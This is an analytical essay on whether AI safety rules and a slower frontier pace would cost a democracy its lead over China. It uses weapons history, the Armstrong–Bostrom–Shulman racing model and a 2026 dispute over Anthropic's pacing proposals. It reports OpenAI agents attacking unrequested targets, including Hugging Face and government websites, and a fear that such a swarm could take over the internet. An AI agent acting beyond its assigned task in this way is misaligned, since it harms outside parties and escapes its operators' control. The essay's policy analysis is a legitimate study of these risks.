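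Secrecy distorts the record in favor of autocracies. American auditors publish lists of late programs, unfinished tasks and failed tests, and members of Congress complain about them in public. China and Russia reveal their programs mainly through parades and contract notices. The failures of Russia's Uran-9 came out only because a researcher described them at a conference. Rivals may therefore seem to move faster partly because American delays are reported in detail and Chinese ones hardly at all. Secrecy could also hide weapons that China has fielded without announcing them. Democracies keep secrets too. Until 2022, Israel's military censor did not let the press report that the country used armed drones, although scholars had years earlier counted it among the first three countries to have them.

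Allies can save a state years of development. Iran gave Russia a working attack drone, and Ukraine received Western intelligence, money and equipment that it could not have produced in time. But allies also bring their own rules. Kreps reports that NATO members apply different confidence thresholds to similar AI systems, so one country's troops might act on a recommendation while another's wait for a person to check it. A democracy that fights alongside others may have to move as slowly as its most cautious ally, even if its own laws would let it go faster.

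## Do safety rules hand an advantage to rivals?

A rule can slow one country more than its rival and still give the rival nothing. The argument that safety rules help rivals depends on five claims:

- The rule is a binding constraint, so removing it would save time.
- The rival has no equal delay of its own.
- The time lost exceeds the country's lead.
- The lost lead has military value.
- The loss outweighs the harm that the rule prevents.

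The argument fails if any of these premises is false. If the rival takes just as long to fix bad data or investigate corruption, the gap stays the same. A country that is twelve months ahead and loses two is still ahead, though the smaller lead may itself be a disadvantage. A lead in a weapon that neither side would use may be worth little. And a rule that gives up a real advantage can still be worthwhile if it prevents something worse.

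The whole argument can be unlikely even if each claim is likely. If each claim has a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 17 percent. A government might reasonably worry about a 17 percent chance of a disastrous loss, but the same reasoning supports safety rules, which also guard against unlikely disasters.

The historical cases test different claims.

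| Claim | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is a binding constraint | Binary shells in the 1980s | True: production began within weeks of the date Congress allowed |
| The rule is a binding constraint | French gas in 1915 | Mostly false: France lacked chlorine |
| The rival has no equal delay | Military AI in China | Doubtful: Chinese officers describe similar trouble with data and testing |
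| The time lost exceeds the lead | The armed Predator | False: the treaty review took under three months, and Russia was years behind |
| The lost lead has military value | Soviet chemical weapons | Doubtful: Moscow gained little from its larger stockpile |
| The lost lead has military value | Chinese drone sales | Partly true: China gained customers and influence |
| The loss outweighs the harm prevented | Finland's landmines | Disputed: Finland lost a defensive weapon, but mines also kill civilians |

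### Ten-year programs and six-month models

Most of these weapons took years to develop, while AI companies replace their models within months. A two-month delay lengthens a ten-year weapons program by less than 2 percent, but a six-month model cycle by a third. The history of slow programs may therefore understate the relative delay a rule would cause in AI. The armed Predator, one of the fastest projects in the record, is a closer comparison. Its treaty review and a factory holiday took up about 16 percent of the project's time.

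The delays can also add up. Over two years, a developer without the rule would complete four six-month cycles, while a developer with it would complete three eight-month cycles. If the basic cycle shrank to three months, the same two-month wait would lengthen it by two-thirds. Shorter cycles are a real possibility, because METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

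If officials take two months to check each model, the delays add up only when work on the next model has to wait for the check. If engineers can start the next model during the check, the lag stays at two months. Overlapping the work this way becomes harder as companies use each new model to help build its successor. A rule that keeps the newest model out of the laboratory then slows research, although engineers can keep working with the previous model.

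### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple formal model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and taking precautions slows them down. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses only its safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

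A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, each losing team gets 1 minus e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety, s, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But each of n equal teams would have won 1/n of the time without the cut, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(e × n). If this value is above 1, they choose complete safety.

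Extra rivals make everyone less careful. A team in a crowded race probably won't win, so it has less to lose by taking risks. Suppose enmity is e = 1 and μ = 2, which means that differences in capability can be worth up to twice as much as abandoning every precaution. Two teams choose complete safety, a level of 1. Five teams each choose 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. Halving the enmity between the five lowers that risk to 20 percent.

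More information also increases the risk of disaster. The table shows this risk for the same values of e and μ, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks. But if enmity is low and capability matters little, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the group is more likely to include a strong team that has no need to take risks.

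Armstrong and colleagues did not include a law in their model, but its effect can be calculated. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, both know this, and e = 1. Without a law, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins, with an 80 percent risk of disaster. If a law forces complete safety on the leader alone, its score falls to 0.5. The rival can then win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the risk of disaster falls to about 20 percent. If the law binds both teams, the leader wins and there is no disaster.

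So in a close race, a rule that binds one side can let the other win and still make disaster less likely. Whether that is a good trade for the leader depends on how bad losing would be. With enmity of 0.2 or less, the rival would have no reason to overtake, because it would be at least as well off letting the careful leader win. The model simplifies by assuming that there is a single race with a single winner and that care always reduces speed.

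### Can rivals agree to hold back?

If an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at almost everything, is instead a "trust dilemma". Each state prefers mutual restraint to a race, and races only if it expects the other to. States could then avoid the race if each could check that the other was keeping its word.

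One argument for safety rules starts from an assumption held by those racing to build superintelligence, that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That would require a leap in capability too sudden for rivals to keep up with, and the leap would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. But developers would be most likely to lose control of the system during a sudden leap, and a rival that expected one might attack to prevent it. If the assumption is right, then, safety rules become more valuable along with the lead itself.

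Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a different kind of restraint, in which the United States would persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could commit itself, for example, by making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. They warn that a promise that is hard to break today may be easy to break once AI has made the country far stronger, and that the officials who made it may change their minds or leave office. They think restraint is more feasible if rivals are unsure what AI can do, because partial reassurance may then be enough to prevent a war. In the racing model, such reassurance would lower enmity and make every team more careful.

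The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons program partly because it doubted that the Americans had given up theirs, so any agreement on AI would need inspections. Inspections could themselves create risk, because in the racing model, rivals who learn they are close become less careful. Inspectors might reduce that risk by reporting on safety practices without revealing how capable each side's AI systems are.

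### The 2026 dispute over pacing

In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it was basically impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on developing it, according to Le Grand Continent's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). He reversed his position on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

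The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 29 September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By the end of November the government had passed no new laws on the subject, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation but rejected a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He instead suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, in which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. His company, Anthropic, adopted a period of only 14 days. The Straits Times linked the shorter period to competition and investor pressure, which is the race argument applied to companies instead of countries.

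Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would postpone them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, and the forecast for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

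Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Lifland's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a powerful company obtains for its own benefit. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, but the makers of many small, specialized models cannot. The charge has some basis. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public, so it could benefit if everyone slowed down.

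But the waiting period covers only models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would not affect most small companies. Testing rules might, depending on how Congress wrote them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits, which would be an odd position for a company seeking protection.

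In September, Sacks had told the companies to slow down on their own and let product liability discipline them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, so he was also not arguing that a slower pace would help China. His objection is about who should impose the delay and who should pay for it. Even if he is right about regulatory capture, the rules might not cause the United States to lose its lead, although weaker competition at home could eventually slow it down.

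OpenAI has already delayed some of its work without any law requiring it. It paused the training of its most capable models in September, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra late that month over safety concerns. Customers never got that model, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and may not have been late. OpenAI's engineers may have already been working on it, and what they learned from the failed tests may have helped. Given the short wait, shelving GPT-6.1 probably delayed OpenAI by weeks or a few months at most.

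### The case that rules cost a lead

The United States has only a small lead over China in AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) described Chinese progress more than a year before the pacing dispute, and even supporters of pacing now put the American lead in research at a few months. If the lead is four months, a 90-day wait could use up three-quarters of it.

Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does but agrees that the United States' lead is short. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risks very small, far longer than that lead, and therefore wants an agreement with China. If China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

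A short delay could also have lasting effects. If better AI speeds up AI research, a small lead may grow into a large one, and a democracy that lost its lead while this was happening might never regain it. Landmines did not carry this risk, because a country could not use its mines to invent better ones.

Supporters of pacing often reply that the United States has far more computing power than China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading laboratory. It estimates that China has enough to match American training runs on about 100,000 chips, and possibly to keep up as runs grow to 300,000 or 500,000. But it also expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, so China may find it harder to keep up by concentrating its chips.

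Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would help China. To benefit militarily, China would have to turn a better model into better forces. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how a slightly better model leads to military dominance, and why people treat models as decisive while ignoring manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances. His doubts are most convincing if AI improves gradually. If a model could suddenly break into an enemy's networks on a large scale, the lead might matter before either side had time to reorganize its forces.

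### The case that they do not

The best argument that the United States could slow AI development without falling behind China rests on its main advantage, its supply of AI chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, a lead of several years. RAND's 2025 estimate was lower, at about six times as much, with 77 percent of the world total in the United States and 12 percent in China.

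Research speeds up less than computing power grows, because some experiments have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese competitor and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, a company that stopped for two months would regain its old lead a little over two months after resuming. The United States could also run about nine times as many AI systems as China in its economy and armed forces, even if both countries' models were equally good.

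By these figures, American companies do research nearly twice as fast, yet they are only a few months ahead. Copying is probably part of the reason. One method is distillation, in which engineers train a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has argued in its post *2028 AI leadership* that policymakers should disrupt Chinese distillation and tighten export controls. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen.

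*America First*, a newsletter article, suggests that slowing the development of American models would probably also slow Chinese companies if they depend on those models. The gap would still shrink, though, because a rival a few months behind can keep copying what the leader has already done while the leader waits. Taking the lead is harder than catching up, because the rival then has to invent something new.

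Theft could also quickly erase a lead in AI. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study as evidence that American companies are not on track to protect their models from a foreign government. If a rival can steal a model as soon as a company finishes it, delaying the release to improve security could protect the lead better than releasing the model sooner.

Finally, haste can also cause delays. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and the canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that the company has notified more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have been no slower overall if it had avoided some of these failures. The racing model rules this out by assuming that a careful team is always slower. But Parrack does not show that a steadier pace would have prevented the failures, and some companies may race without accidents.

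The outcome depends heavily on how long the rule lasts. A two- or three-month wait might shrink the American lead without ending it, and more chips could help restore it. A slowdown of several years would almost certainly erase a lead of a few months unless China also slowed down or tighter export controls held it back.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Modern AI models are general-purpose, so a rule that delays a leading model affects hospitals, software companies and the armed forces at the same time, and the only close substitute is an older model. An army that gives up anti-personnel mines, by contrast, can partly replace them with artillery, anti-tank mines and drones. A country could therefore lose much more from delaying a leading model than from banning one weapon. Most of that loss would be economic, though, and a rival would gain militarily only if it used its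 own models more effectively in the field.

Companies rather than governments lead AI development. When Congress blocked binary shells, it delayed a weapon that only the Army wanted. An AI company that postpones a model's public release may still use it internally, and could let the armed forces use it first. A release delay might therefore not hold back the military at all, while Amodei's waiting period would slow the company's research without delaying anyone's purchases. Rivals may not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as an extension of American state power.

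AI models are also easier to copy than physical weapons. The United States copied Iran's Shahed drone, but it still had to manufacture each one. Someone who steals an AI model's files has the whole product and needs only chips to run it. A lead in AI may therefore be much shorter than a lead in aircraft. Each month of delay would then use up a larger share of the lead, but the lead would also be less worth protecting at the expense of safety.

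AI safety rules also protect different people than earlier arms limits did. Limits on gas, mines and cyberattacks mostly protected enemies and bystanders, while the country that accepted them gave up a weapon. The rules Amodei proposes are meant to keep a company from losing control of its own system, which could harm people in its own country first. OpenAI's agents reportedly targeted American government websites. The closest historical parallel is the Patriot missile system, whose automation killed allied and American airmen.
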